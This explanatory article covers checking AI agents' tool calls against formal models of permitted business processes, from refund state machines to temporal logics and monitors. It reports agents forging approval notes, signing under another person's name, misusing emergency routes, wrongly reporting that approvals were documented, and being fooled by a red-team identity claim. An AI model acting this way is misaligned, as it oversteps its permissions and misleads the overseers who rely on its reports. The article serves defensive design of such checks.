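# Checking AI agents against formal models of permitted business processes

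## The idea: checking each action against a permitted process

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by making a series of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to a piece of software, with a name and arguments. For example, `refund(order 4417, €140)` is a request to a payment system to return €140 to whoever placed order 4417. The model reads the result of each call and chooses the next one, until it stops. Companies give such agents tools to answer customers, book travel, pay refunds and change records. Most of this work already has a manual for employees, which describes in ordinary language which steps must come before others and whose agreement is needed.

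Checking an agent against a permitted process means comparing each of its tool calls with a formal specification of that process, a set of rules exact enough for an ordinary program to apply without using another language model. The program can check a record of the calls afterwards, or it can sit between the agent and its tools and reject a call before it runs. Engineers have long checked circuits and protocols this way, and researchers in business process management, the study of how organisations coordinate their work, were comparing recorded work with process models well before language models could call tools.

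A company that wanted certainty could write the whole refund procedure as a conventional program, but it would lose the agent's ability to work out what a customer means, which order the complaint concerns and whether the policy covers it. *Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), calls the alternative "framed autonomy". It uses "automation" for running a predefined workflow exactly, and "autonomy" for an agent that chooses how to act inside an explicit process frame. The frame only has to rule out the sequences of actions that the organisation would not accept.

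### Traces, and why the outcome is not enough

A checker reads the trace, the ordered list of what happened in one case. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which presents a rule language for agents, records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. Many rules need less detail, so a labelling step turns each call or result into an event, a single symbol such as `identify` or `notify`. The rules refer to these events.

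Two different traces can produce the same result. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of an agent that answers questions about a body of code. In one run it searches, opens the file and answers from what it found. In the other it gives the same answer from memory, without retrieving anything. Anyone who grades only the answer will score the two runs the same, even though answering from memory will fail when the code has changed since the model learned it.

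The same problem arises in customer service, where money is at stake. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in conversation with simulated customers and compares the final database with the goal state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how three models achieved their successes on the benchmark's airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. When they disqualified those runs, GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 0.79 to 0.58 and Mistral-Large-3's from 0.68 to 0.16.

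These figures come from a language model judge, although the researchers read all 131 of the tainted airline successes and upheld about 94% to 95% of them. More important here, their six tests also cover what the agent told the customer, such as an invented price or a policy that does not exist, and a program that checks tool calls would miss most of that. Actions that broke policy made up 35.1% of the errors in GPT-5's tainted airline successes and 24.2% of those in Mistral-Large-3's. Not every breach is serious, either. *AgentPex*, the checking tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), flagged 128 of 140 traces because Claude had written to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the system's protocol did not allow but a customer would probably not mind.

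### How often agents break written procedures

*PROBE* (2026) treats policy compliance as something to measure separately from capability and harmful content. Compliance covers which tool the agent may call, with which arguments, after which confirmations, in which database states and with which disclosures. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement in *SOPBench*. They wrote the operating procedures of seven customer-service domains as code, gave agents the same procedures in prose, and ran 18 models on more than 900 cases. Many otherwise strong models passed only 30% to 50% of the cases.

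The first version of that work, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), explains why checking only the final state is not enough. An agent can skip the verification, guess that a customer qualifies and turn out to be right. The researchers therefore also compared the order of each agent's calls with a graph of prerequisites, and violations of that order were the most common error. However, an agent also fails if it refuses something the rules allow, so not every failed case involves a forbidden action.

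The same caution applies to *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best configuration in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials, but most of the criteria concern required output. The individual failures are more informative than the pass rate. One handbook required a manager's approval for any item above $5,000, and the approval on a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted it, wrongly reasoned that the analyst was the finance controller, and cleared the item. It then reported that every large item had documented approval.

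For violation rates proper, the most useful recent source is Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*. They built 97 work scenarios in which the agent cannot finish the task without breaking a rule, so that the only compliant course is to stop short and say so. They varied where the rule stood and whether the software pressed the agent to carry on, with an instruction to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders. The averages over 12 open models were:

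| Where the agent meets the rule | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. With the rule in a document and no pressure, six models broke it in 50% to 66% of tasks and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and because the goal conflicts with the rule in every scenario, the rates don't measure behavior in ordinary cases where the two agree.

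Almost none of these violations happened because the agent hadn't seen the rule. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In one run, a research-grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B tried to sign under an authorised signer's name, but the tool refused. After two reminders, the model noted that the emergency route was meant for payments returned by a bank, then used it to make the payment anyway. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the model kept following it through six reminders.

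An agent can also break a rule without being pressured to. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small open models on three kinds of request, including refunds above an approval limit. In half of the runs, the agent first handled an item whose restriction had been properly lifted. Agents that correctly released this item were more likely to release the next one, which was still restricted. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations rose from 1 in 192 runs without the earlier item to 45 in 192 with it, pooled over the three kinds of request. The prompts did not state the rule, so the models had to infer it from the records, which makes the test harder than most deployments. But writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model the researchers tried. The models could apply the rule but failed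 to check whether the current item was still restricted, which a very simple program can track well.

### A refund process as a state machine

Suppose an online shop gives its agent six tools. `identify` confirms who the customer is, `look_up` opens the order, `approve` puts a proposed refund before an employee, `refund` pays, `notify` tells the customer, and `close` ends the case. The rules are these:

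- Identification and look-up, in either order, come before any approval and any refund.
- A refund above €100 needs a person's approval first.
- A case has at most one refund.
- After a refund, the agent notifies the customer before it closes the case.
- Every case ends with `close`, and nothing comes after it.

A case may close without a refund, for example because the order is too old. The labelling step adds `approve` to the trace only when the employee agrees. It labels refunds of up to €100 `refund_small` and larger ones `refund_large`.

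A state machine is a finite set of states and the events that lead from one to another. Eight states are enough for the refund process, plus a ninth, "breach", which no event leads out of. In the table below, each row is a state, each column is an event, and each cell gives the state that follows when that event occurs.

| State | `identify` | `look_up` | `approve` | `refund_small` | `refund_large` | `notify` | `close` |
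|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Identified | Found | breach | breach | breach | stay | Closed |
| Identified | stay | Ready | breach | breach | breach | stay | Closed |
| Found | Ready | stay | breach | breach | breach | stay | Closed |
| Ready | stay | stay | Approved | Paid | breach | stay | Closed |
| Approved | stay | stay | stay | Paid | Paid | stay | Closed |
| Paid | stay | stay | stay | breach | breach | Told | breach |
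| Told | stay | stay | stay | breach | breach | stay | Closed |
| Closed | breach | breach | breach | breach | breach | breach | breach |

A trace is permitted if it ends in Closed. For a customer who is owed €140, the trace `identify`, `look_up`, `approve`, `refund_large`, `notify`, `close` leads from Start through Identified, Ready, Approved, Paid and Told to Closed, so the machine accepts it.

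If the agent skips the approval, the trace becomes `identify`, `look_up`, `refund_large`, `notify`, `close`. The first two events lead to Ready. In that row, the cell for a large refund is "breach", and no later event can undo it. The right customer has still received the right amount, been notified and had the case closed, so a test that checked only the payment and the order's final status would pass both traces.

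In a third possible trace, the agent performs `identify`, `look_up`, and `refund_small`, then stops. No single step was wrong, but the trace ends in Paid and the customer has heard nothing. The shop's rules therefore include both safety rules and obligations. A safety rule is broken at a specific step, and no later step can repair the breach. An obligation is something the agent must do before the case may end.

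### The same rules in temporal logic

A table of states soon becomes unwieldy, and a reader cannot easily see which rule produced each "breach" entry. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) lets each rule be written as its own formula. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) credits LTLf to De Giacomo and Vardi, who in 2013 adapted an older logic that was designed for infinite sequences. Business cases end, and *Time to Reason* (2026) lists process mining, the analysis of recorded business processes, among the fields where finite traces are the more natural choice.

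A formula is true or false at a given position in the trace. An event name is true at a position if that event occurred there, and in the refund process each position holds exactly one event. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean not, and, or, and if–then. The operators for time, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas, are:

- **Next**, X φ: there is a next position, and φ is true there.
- **Until**, φ U ψ: ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from now up to the one before it.
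- **Eventually**, F φ: φ is true now or at some later position. This is short for *true* U φ.
- **Always**, G φ: φ is true now and at every later position. This is short for ¬F¬φ.
- **Weak until**, φ W ψ: either φ U ψ, or φ stays true to the end of the trace and ψ need never come. This is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

The definitions of next and until follow *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014). With `refund` as shorthand for `refund_small` ∨ `refund_large`, the shop's rules become:

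1. ¬(`approve` ∨ `refund`) W `identify`
2. ¬(`approve` ∨ `refund`) W `look_up`
3. ¬`refund_large` W `approve`
4. G(`refund` → ¬X F `refund`)
5. G(`refund` → (¬`close` U `notify`))
6. F `close` ∧ G(`close` → ¬X *true*)

The first formula forbids any approval or refund until identification happens, and forbids them entirely if it never does. Formula 3 uses the weak until because the strong until would require an approval in every case, even for a refund of €20. Formula 5 needs the strong until because the weak until alone would allow a case that stops after the payment.

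Formula 4 allows no further refunds after the first. In formula 6, X *true* means that a next position exists, so ¬X *true* holds only at the last event, and the formula requires that event to be a `close`. In the older logic there is always a next position, as *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) points out, so no trace could satisfy formula 6. A trace satisfies all six formulas exactly when the table leads it to Closed. Analysts can specify processes more easily with BPMN, a flowchart notation, or Declare, a set of rule templates.

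### The argument in five premises

Panavas and colleagues conclude from their results that companies should for now enforce hard controls outside the model, in programs that check each tool call. The hope behind that advice rests on an argument with five premises:

1. A checkable language can express the rules.
2. Every consequential action passes the checker, which records it as the right event.
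3. The checker can stop a breach before it takes effect.
4. A permitted way to finish remains, and the agent takes it.
5. The rules forbid what the organisation would forbid and allow what the work needs.

If all five premises hold, the agent does the work within the permitted process. The argument also applies to individual rules, so a business that can meet the premises only for its approval rule can still conclude that the agent follows that rule.

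The first three premises ensure only that no forbidden sequence takes effect, and a checker that rejected every call would ensure that too. The rates above are mainly evidence about whether a company needs a checker. With many of the models tested it seems to need one, but the rates do not show that a checker would work.

The second premise is easy to underrate. In Unfinished-Bench, Muse Glimmer 30B was working on a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. It added a false note saying the chief had approved by email, then submitted the return with an override option. If the shop's labelling step took `approve` from a note like that, the machine would move to Approved and allow the large refund. The self-approval in the HANDBOOK.md task is a milder version, because the message was genuine but came from the wrong person. In both cases the outcome could be wrong even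 if the formulas were correct.

Premise 4 depends partly on the rules and partly on the model. In the refund process, an agent in Ready whose request for approval goes unanswered can still close the case without paying, but no checker can make it choose that permitted ending. Lee and colleagues had a judge examine 178 violations committed under pressure. In 52 of them, the agent took an exception path after the normal one was blocked, which suggests that some agents will respond to a rejection by looking for another way through.

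The fifth premise is that the formal rules match what the shop wants. The machine above doesn't check whether the customer was owed anything, and because its events carry no exact amounts, an approval for €140 would also cover a refund of €900. Rules can also block actions the shop wants, particularly where the manual is ambiguous. In one HANDBOOK.md task, the procedure's author had changed it by email the day before, and the correct course was to follow the email. A checker built from the handbook alone would have enforced the old version.

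## Fixed workflows and rules that leave the order open

A shop can give an agent its refund process in two ways. It can write a workflow program that tracks the current step and calls the language model only inside a step, for instance to work out which order a complaint concerns. Or it can set rules that exclude some steps and let the agent choose among the rest. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, from the software company Salesforce, credits Anthropic with a widely cited version of this distinction. In that version, predefined code paths direct the models in a workflow, whereas an agent directs its own process and use of tools.

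### Flowcharts and Petri nets

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard flowchart notation in which boxes stand for activities, arrows for their order, and diamonds ("gateways") for points where the flow splits or joins. A case takes one branch at an exclusive gateway; at a parallel gateway it takes all of them, in any order, and continues only when the last has finished. In *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management*, Pesic and van der Aalst wrote that languages of this type "strictly prescribe how to work".

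A Petri net describes such a flow more exactly. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which a net consists of places, transitions and arcs between them. Places hold tokens, and transitions stand for activities. A transition may fire if each of its input places holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The distribution of tokens, called the marking, is the current state of the case. The net also has an initial and a final marking.

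Suppose the shop adds a third check, `check_return`, which confirms that the warehouse has received the parcel. A net for refunds above €100 could look like this:

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| open the case (records no event) | New | Customer unknown, Order unread, Parcel unchecked |
| `identify` | Customer unknown | Customer known |
| `look_up` | Order unread | Order read |
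| `check_return` | Parcel unchecked | Parcel checked |
| `approve` | Customer known, Order read, Parcel checked | Approved |
| `refund_large` | Approved | Paid |
| `notify` | Paid | Told |
| `close` | Told | Closed |

The case begins with one token in New and should end with one in Closed. After `identify` and `look_up`, the tokens are in Customer known, Order read and Parcel unchecked. `approve` can't fire yet because Parcel checked is empty. A second `look_up` can't fire either, since the first one took the only token from Order unread.

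The three checks can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and the steps after them follow a single fixed sequence, so the net permits exactly six traces. Drawing the checks in sequence would permit only one trace.

### Letting a program hold the state

Mui describes an early refund agent that had no such program. An engineer testing it for weaknesses typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay.

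Salesforce's Agent Graph represents a process as nodes (tasks) and edges (the transitions between them). Some edges have a validation gate. A refund case starts in an identity node and can leave it only after a verification function returns success. It then goes to refund authorisation, to escalation or to a node that resolves ambiguity. Each node has its own model, tools and instructions, so the model can word its request for the order number to suit the customer, but it can't influence whether the customer counts as verified. Mui advises asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate, which is none for verification and a great deal for the wording of a question.

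The best argument for a fixed workflow is that the agent can't skip a step even if it finds a reason to, because the program decides when the next step becomes available. Mui's account explains how this prevents skipped steps, but it doesn't include violation rates with and without the graph, so it doesn't show how much the design improves compliance overall.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It kept the rules, the model and the episodes fixed and varied only how the agent learned the state of its task. The agent had either the raw transcript alone, a checklist, directives at each turn, or a gate that refused any action the state did not allow. Results improved with the agent's capability in every condition except the gate, where they stayed flat because no agent could commit a booking that violated the recorded state. For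 both open models, the written state failed at every task size, and letting the model reason at each turn fixed this problem only for a frontier model.

Once a gate enforces the state, the outcome depends on whether the program's record of the state is correct. In this experiment, the program had to compile that record from a written brief and revise it after a message partway through. If Salesforce's verification function returned success for the wrong person, every later node would run as if the verification were correct.

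A fixed workflow also needs a way to handle unexpected events. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system of agents for engineering simulations, the execution agent generates modelling operations and then moves to verification. If a check fails, the agent moves to refinement and then back to verification. It commits the step only when the check passes. If the agent itself fails in any of these states, it enters a recoverable pause.

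An agent's failures are easier to foresee than customers' requests. Mui concedes that hard-coded decision trees break as soon as a customer phrases something in a way their designers did not anticipate. Agent Graph handles unexpected phrasing by having a model interpret it inside each node, but it helps less with requests that need a different route. If a customer decides halfway through a refund to take a replacement instead, somebody must already have drawn an edge for that change. Van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg made the same complaint about workflow systems in *Declarative workflows* (2009), writing that these systems support work well as long as it is structured and needs little flexibility.

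A subtler problem arises when a branch depends on information the process can't verify. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-expense process in which the traveller marks each claim as internal or customer-facing. Internal claims need the manager's approval, while customer-facing claims go to an expense handler who assesses the documentation. The process can't check the mark, so a traveller with good documentation who mainly wants the money will mark the claim as customer-facing even if it is internal, and every later step will still follow the diagram. The shop would have the same problem if it let the model decide whether a refund counted as small, so the program has to read the amount directly from the payment call.

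### Rules in Declare

Declare takes the opposite approach. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) name it as one of two prominent languages for describing processes by constraints, the other being Dynamic Condition-Response Graphs. A Declare specification is a list of templates with event names filled in. Each template stands for an LTLf formula, and a trace has to satisfy all of them. Three templates cover much of the refund process, if the shop also gets a tool `replace` that sends a new item:

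| Constraint | LTLf formula | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence(A, B) | ¬B W A | No `refund` before `check_return` |
| Response(A, B) | G(A → F B) | After every `refund`, a `notify` |
| Not-coexistence(A, B) | F A → ¬F B | Never both `refund` and `replace` in one case |

The formula for precedence follows *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024), and the other two follow *Time to Reason*.

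Response is weaker than the shop's own rule, which says that after each refund the agent must not close the case until it has notified the customer (¬`close` U `notify`). Response alone would accept a trace in which the agent closes the case first and notifies the customer afterwards. But another of the shop's rules allows nothing after `close`, so the `notify` that response requires must come before it. Together, the two constraints have the same effect as the stricter formula. Constraints typically combine this way in Declare, where the permitted process consists of every trace that no constraint excludes.

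One precedence constraint for each of the three checks again permits all six orders. In general, *n* independent checks can run in *n*! orders, so five checks would have 120, compared with one in a fixed sequence. A net with parallel branches permits the same orders, but the constraints also allow three things that the net above rejects: a second `look_up` when the customer realises that the first order number was wrong, a message halfway through to say that the parcel has arrived, and closing the case without a refund because the order is too old. To allow these in the net, its designer would have to anticipate each one and add a transition for it.

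Declarative models shift decisions from the workflow system to its user, according to *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021). In an agent, the language model makes those decisions, which is attractive if it makes them well. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes Autogrammar, an agent built this way that works out formal grammars (rules for well-formed text in a given format) from documentation and execution data. A program defines the choices, the model picks among them, and temporal constraints exclude some. If the model proposes an excluded choice, the program discards it and samples again.

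All four versions of Autogrammar had safety constraints, such as never using the test data during training. They differed in additional constraints that encoded learning strategies, and some of these improved performance significantly. So constraints can also include advice on doing the work well, which a company might otherwise put in a prompt with no guarantee that the agent would follow it.

### What happens to a forgotten step

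Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues state the principle behind Declare in *Constraint-Based Workflow Models*: "everything that does not violate constraints is allowed". A conventional workflow instead forbids whatever it does not list.

Fixed workflows and rules that leave the order open differ in notation and in how people normally use them, but either can often describe the same set of traces. An author who leaves nothing out can therefore often use either one. Wittlinger and colleagues translate both into state machines, provided that no place in the Petri net ever holds more than one token. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) translates workflow nets directly into Declare if they are sound, which roughly means that a case can always reach its proper end. De Giacomo and colleagues write their travel-expense flowchart as 18 temporal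 formulas, several of which fix the next event.

Suppose, though, that the shop gives its agent a new tool, `credit`, which adds store credit to a customer's account, and somebody forgets to update the specification. The net has no transition with that name, so the agent can't use the tool, and some customers who would have accepted credit leave annoyed. The constraints don't mention `credit` either, but this means the agent may add €140 to an account without identifying anyone, and the checker will report a compliant trace. The missing transition will probably lead to complaints within days, while the missing constraint may go unnoticed until somebody audits the accounts.

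For actions that move money, this seems to me a strong reason to list what the agent may do.

Constraints can also forbid too much, and this can be hard to see from the list. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hidden dependencies", where constraints interact to rule out something that none of them forbids on its own. Suppose the shop allows at most one `notify` per case, to stop agents from pestering customers. An agent uses it to tell a customer that it is looking into the complaint. The agent can no longer pay a refund, because the response constraint would then require a second `notify`. A gate that checked only for rules already broken would allow the refund and leave the agent required to send a notification that the limit forbids.

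Another problem, which Alman and colleagues point out, is that Declare constraints apply to the entire trace, so not-coexistence is a poor substitute for an exclusive choice that can come up more than once. If a customer returns two items and wants a refund for one and a replacement for the other, the constraint in the table blocks the second request, even though the shop meant to limit the customer to one choice per item.

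### Framed autonomy

In their manifesto, Calvanese and colleagues define a frame as a set of rules, restrictions and regulations within which agents may decide as flexibly as possible. They contrast autonomy within a frame with plain automation. They divide frames into normative frames, which contain the requirements an agent must respect, and operational frames, which specify the steps for getting the work done.

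The manifesto gives the example of a normative requirement that an agent reject any student assignment that arrives after the deadline. An operational frame might add that the agent must retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in a database and email the student about the rejection. The manifesto suggests that a single prohibition could replace these three steps: the agent must not delete the rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then decide whether to send the email or update the database first.

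The example also shows that replacing steps with prohibitions can easily drop a requirement, so somebody first has to work out what each step was for. An agent that rejects the assignment, leaves the file where it is, and never emails the student or records anything in the database has still obeyed the prohibition. If the university wants the student to hear about every rejection, it needs a response constraint that requires an email after each rejection.

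Calvanese and colleagues consider BPMN well suited to operational frames and Declare to normative ones, although people mostly use Declare to constrain execution without stating explicitly which constraints are obligations, prohibitions or permissions. They also expect mixtures of the two kinds of frame. In a purchasing process, for example, a central IT system might be the only way to create and pay orders, and enforce the rule that two people must approve them, while agents remain free elsewhere. The manifesto is a research agenda with no experiments, and its open problems include how to elicit and specify frames.

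Alman and colleagues define the mixture precisely as a set of specifications, each with its own list of activities. Each specification may be a Petri net or a group of constraints. For each one, a program removes the events it doesn't list from a copy of the trace and tests the remaining events against it. The trace passes if the remaining events satisfy the specification in every test. The shop could put approval and payment in a small net and use constraints for the rest, an arrangement that Alman and colleagues call "pockets of rigidity".

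However, each net now ignores any event it does not list. The forgotten `credit` tool would pass again unless the shop adds a rule that rejects events that no net lists.

Some frames are looser still, because they penalize violations instead of forbidding them. Wittlinger and colleagues combine a Petri net for treating hip fractures with constraints such as surgery within 36 hours of assessment if the patient's temperature is at most 37°C. Their planner takes an unfinished case and recommends how to continue. It builds on FRAIM, an earlier tool that assigns a penalty for violating each part of the frame and looks for the continuation with the lowest total. The new version also weighs the time a case takes. This helps clinicians find the least bad option when guidelines conflict, but the planner can recommend breaking a rule if following the rules would give a higher total. To prevent large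 refunds without approval, the shop would need an outright ban rather than a penalty.

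## What state machines and temporal rules can and cannot express

The refund machine can ban large refunds without approval, because that rule depends only on which events have happened and in what order. Other rules a shop might want depend on who approved a refund, how old the approval is, or how much money has gone out that day. The first premise of the argument, that a checkable language can express the rules, therefore has to be tested for each rule. More expressive languages exist, but their checkers generally have to store more data.

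### Counting and nesting

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) shows that state machines can express everything LTLf can, and slightly more. LTLf can't count in cycles, so it can't, for instance, express a rule that a step must occur an even number of times.

Suppose the shop has a tool `toggle_hold`, which freezes an active order and reactivates a frozen one. No case may end with the order frozen, so every permitted trace contains an even number of `toggle_hold` events. A machine with two states, Active and Frozen, can enforce this rule by switching state at each event. LTLf cannot express the rule, because each formula has the same truth value on all sufficiently long traces made up only of `toggle_hold` events, whether their length is odd or even.

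If the shop had separate tools called `freeze` and `unfreeze`, the LTLf formula G(`freeze` → F `unfreeze`) would be enough, so a better choice of events can remove the problem. If the shop can't change the tool, it can use De Giacomo and Vardi's extension, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts patterns inside formulas. With *t* for `toggle_hold`, the rule is:

⟨(¬*t*)\*; (*t*; (¬*t*)\*; *t*; (¬*t*)\*)\*⟩ *end*

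A semicolon means "followed by", and a star means "zero or more times". The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting at the current position, matches the pattern ρ, and that φ is true where that stretch ends. *End* is true only when no events are left. LDLf can express everything a state machine can, and reasoning in LDLf is in the same complexity class as reasoning in LTLf.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses LDLf for rules that depend on the status of other rules. For example, the shop could require the agent to report an unapproved refund to the finance team, but only once the approval rule can no longer be satisfied.

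Formulas from the older logic of infinite traces can also change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F `review` means that reviews never stop happening. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, a formula of this form constrains only the last event, so it would accept a case with a single review at the end.

State machines fail when sub-tasks can nest to any depth. To settle a refund, the agent may have to open a claim against the supplier, which may lead to a claim against the courier, and so on. The shop wants the agent to settle each claim before the one it came from. Suppose a machine with *n* states could enforce this. The agent may have opened any number of claims from 0 to *n*, which makes *n* + 1 situations, so at least two of them must share a state. The machine then has to accept the same endings for both, although one needs more settlements than the other.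 *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*, a 2026 paper, mentions the same limit for the call stack of a recursive program.

A checker with a stack, a list that it changes only at the top, can handle any depth of nesting. But a company can usually cap the depth, and then a state machine is enough. With three kinds of claim and at most five open at once, the machine needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 states. Drawing it by hand would be tedious, but a program can generate it quickly.

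### Names, amounts and clocks

Suppose employees can ask the agent to pay refunds. The shop requires someone other than the requester to approve a large refund, at most 24 hours before the agent pays it. The events used so far contain neither names nor times, so this rule needs a richer language that can refer to both.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables for data ("first-order") and time limits on the temporal operators ("metric"). A trace in MFOTL is a series of time points, each with a timestamp and a finite set of events with arguments, such as `approve`(4417, 140, Dana). Besides the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), its formulas use operators such as these:

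- **Once**, ONCE[0, 24h] φ: φ is true now or was true at some time point in the last 24 hours.
- **Since**, φ SINCE[0, 24h] ψ: ψ is true now or was true at some time point in the last 24 hours, and φ has been true at every time point after that.
- **Eventually**, F[0, 24h] φ: φ is true now or will be at some time point in the next 24 hours.

Let `refund`(*o*, *a*, *q*) mean that the agent pays €*a* on order *o* at the request of *q*, and `approve`(*o*, *a*, *p*) that *p* approves this payment. The shop's two requirements fit into one formula:

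G ∀*o*, *a*, *q*. (`refund`(*o*, *a*, *q*) ∧ *a* > 100 → ∃*p*. (*p* ≠ *q* ∧ ONCE[0, 24h] `approve`(*o*, *a*, *p*)))

The original state machine let an approval for €140 cover a refund of €900. The formula prevents this by requiring the approval and the refund to be for the same order and amount. It would still let one approval cover two identical refunds, but the shop already has a rule against paying twice.

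Checking a daily limit also requires addition. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that ordinary temporal logic over past events cannot aggregate numbers, so a rate over a rolling window needs a richer logic or a special encoding. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extended with sums, counts and averages. In its example, each user may withdraw at most $10,000 within 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports a breach with a total of $12,000. Charlie's two withdrawals total $11,000, but they are 40 days apart, so he stays within the limit.

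For a limit of €1,000 a day per customer, with `paid`(*c*, *a*) for a refund of €*a* to customer *c*, the shop could write:

G ∀*c*, *s*. ([SUM *a*. ONCE[0, 24h) (`paid`(*c*, *a*) ∧ tp(*i*))](*s*; *c*) → *s* ≤ 1000)

The expression in square brackets adds up each customer's refunds from the last 24 hours to give *s*. The term tp(*i*) records the number of the time point. MFOTL works with sets, where duplicates count once, so without tp(*i*) two €600 refunds to the same customer at different time points would merge into one and stay within the limit. Equal refunds to the same customer at the same time point would still merge, so each event should also carry a payment number.

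The formula must also define "a day". A customer who receives €900 at 23:30 and another €900 an hour later is within the limit for each calendar day, but the two payments would count as a breach under the formula above.

### What the monitor has to remember

For a state machine, a monitor needs only the current state, however long the trace becomes. For MFOTL it may have to keep parts of the past:

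| Rule | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|
| No large refund without approval | The current state of the case |
| Approval at most 24 hours old, by someone other than the requester | Order, amount, approver and latest time of each approval from the last 24 hours |
| At most €1,000 per customer in 24 hours | Customer, amount and time of each refund from the last 24 hours |
| No refund to a bank account that was ever reported stolen | Every reported account, indefinitely |

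A time limit lets the monitor discard old records, but a window containing many events can still take a lot of time and memory to monitor. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) includes a test designed so that the relevant event occurs very often. MonPoly scaled badly because it stored every occurrence inside the window, while the paper's own tool, Reelay, took constant time as the window grew. In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the trace read so far.

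This is unlikely to be a problem for a shop. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked more than 26 billion logged events from two years by splitting the log into slices and monitoring each slice separately. They checked the events after they had happened, but a shop with a few thousand refunds a day has far fewer events to check.

MonPoly requires rules about the future to have a deadline. If the agent must notify a customer within two hours of a refund, MonPoly gives its verdict after reading the next two hours of events. It rejects a formula that requires a notification "eventually" without a deadline, because on an endless stream a verdict might never come. The refund process avoids this problem because each case ends with `close`.

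Checking a recorded trace remains practical with all these additions, but proving in advance that no trace can break a rule may become undecidable once the data are unbounded.

### One machine per order

If the agent handles ten orders at once, each in one of six states, a single machine that tracks them all needs a state for every combination, or 6^10 = 60,466,176 states. An eleventh order would raise this to about 363 million.

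A checker can avoid this by running a copy of the six-state machine for each order. It reads the order number in each tool call and updates only that order's copy. The copies share one table, so for ten orders the checker stores that table and ten current states. When a new order arrives, it starts another copy. The checker for Elkoussy and Perez's rule language works similarly. It collects the objects that appear in the trace, substitutes each one into the rule and evaluates the resulting rules independently.

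This works for any rule that applies to each order separately and depends only on events that name that order. Examples include approval before payment, one refund per order, and notification before closing. The rule that the approver must not be the requester also qualifies, because both names appear in events about the same order.

The daily refund limit cannot be checked with a separate machine for each order. If a customer receives €400 on each of three orders in one day, each order's machine accepts its refund even though the €1,200 total exceeds the limit. Splitting the trace by customer instead of by order solves this. A rule that at most three orders may await approval at once applies across all customers, but checking it requires only a shared counter alongside the per-order machines.

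Some rules that link orders are harder to divide among separate state machines. Suppose the shop wants to prevent employees from trading favours, so nobody may approve a refund for a colleague who has approved one of theirs. The two approvals concern different orders, and the two people swap roles between them. One machine for each pair of employees would work, but a staff of 100 has 4,950 pairs. MFOTL can express the rule directly, but checking it requires keeping every past approval with both names.

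### Rules that compare traces

Each rule above divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones, and a system satisfies the rule if all its traces are permitted. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a rule a trace property. They show that some important policies must instead be expressed as hyperproperties, which permit or forbid whole sets of traces. Under these policies, whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others the system could produce.

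Many of these policies concern the flow of information. Suppose the agent can see a customer's nationality, which must not affect the refund decision. Two customers of different nationalities make the same claim with the same evidence, and the agent pays one and refuses the other. Either decision might be defensible alone, and neither trace contains a forbidden step, so the breach can be found only by comparing the two traces.

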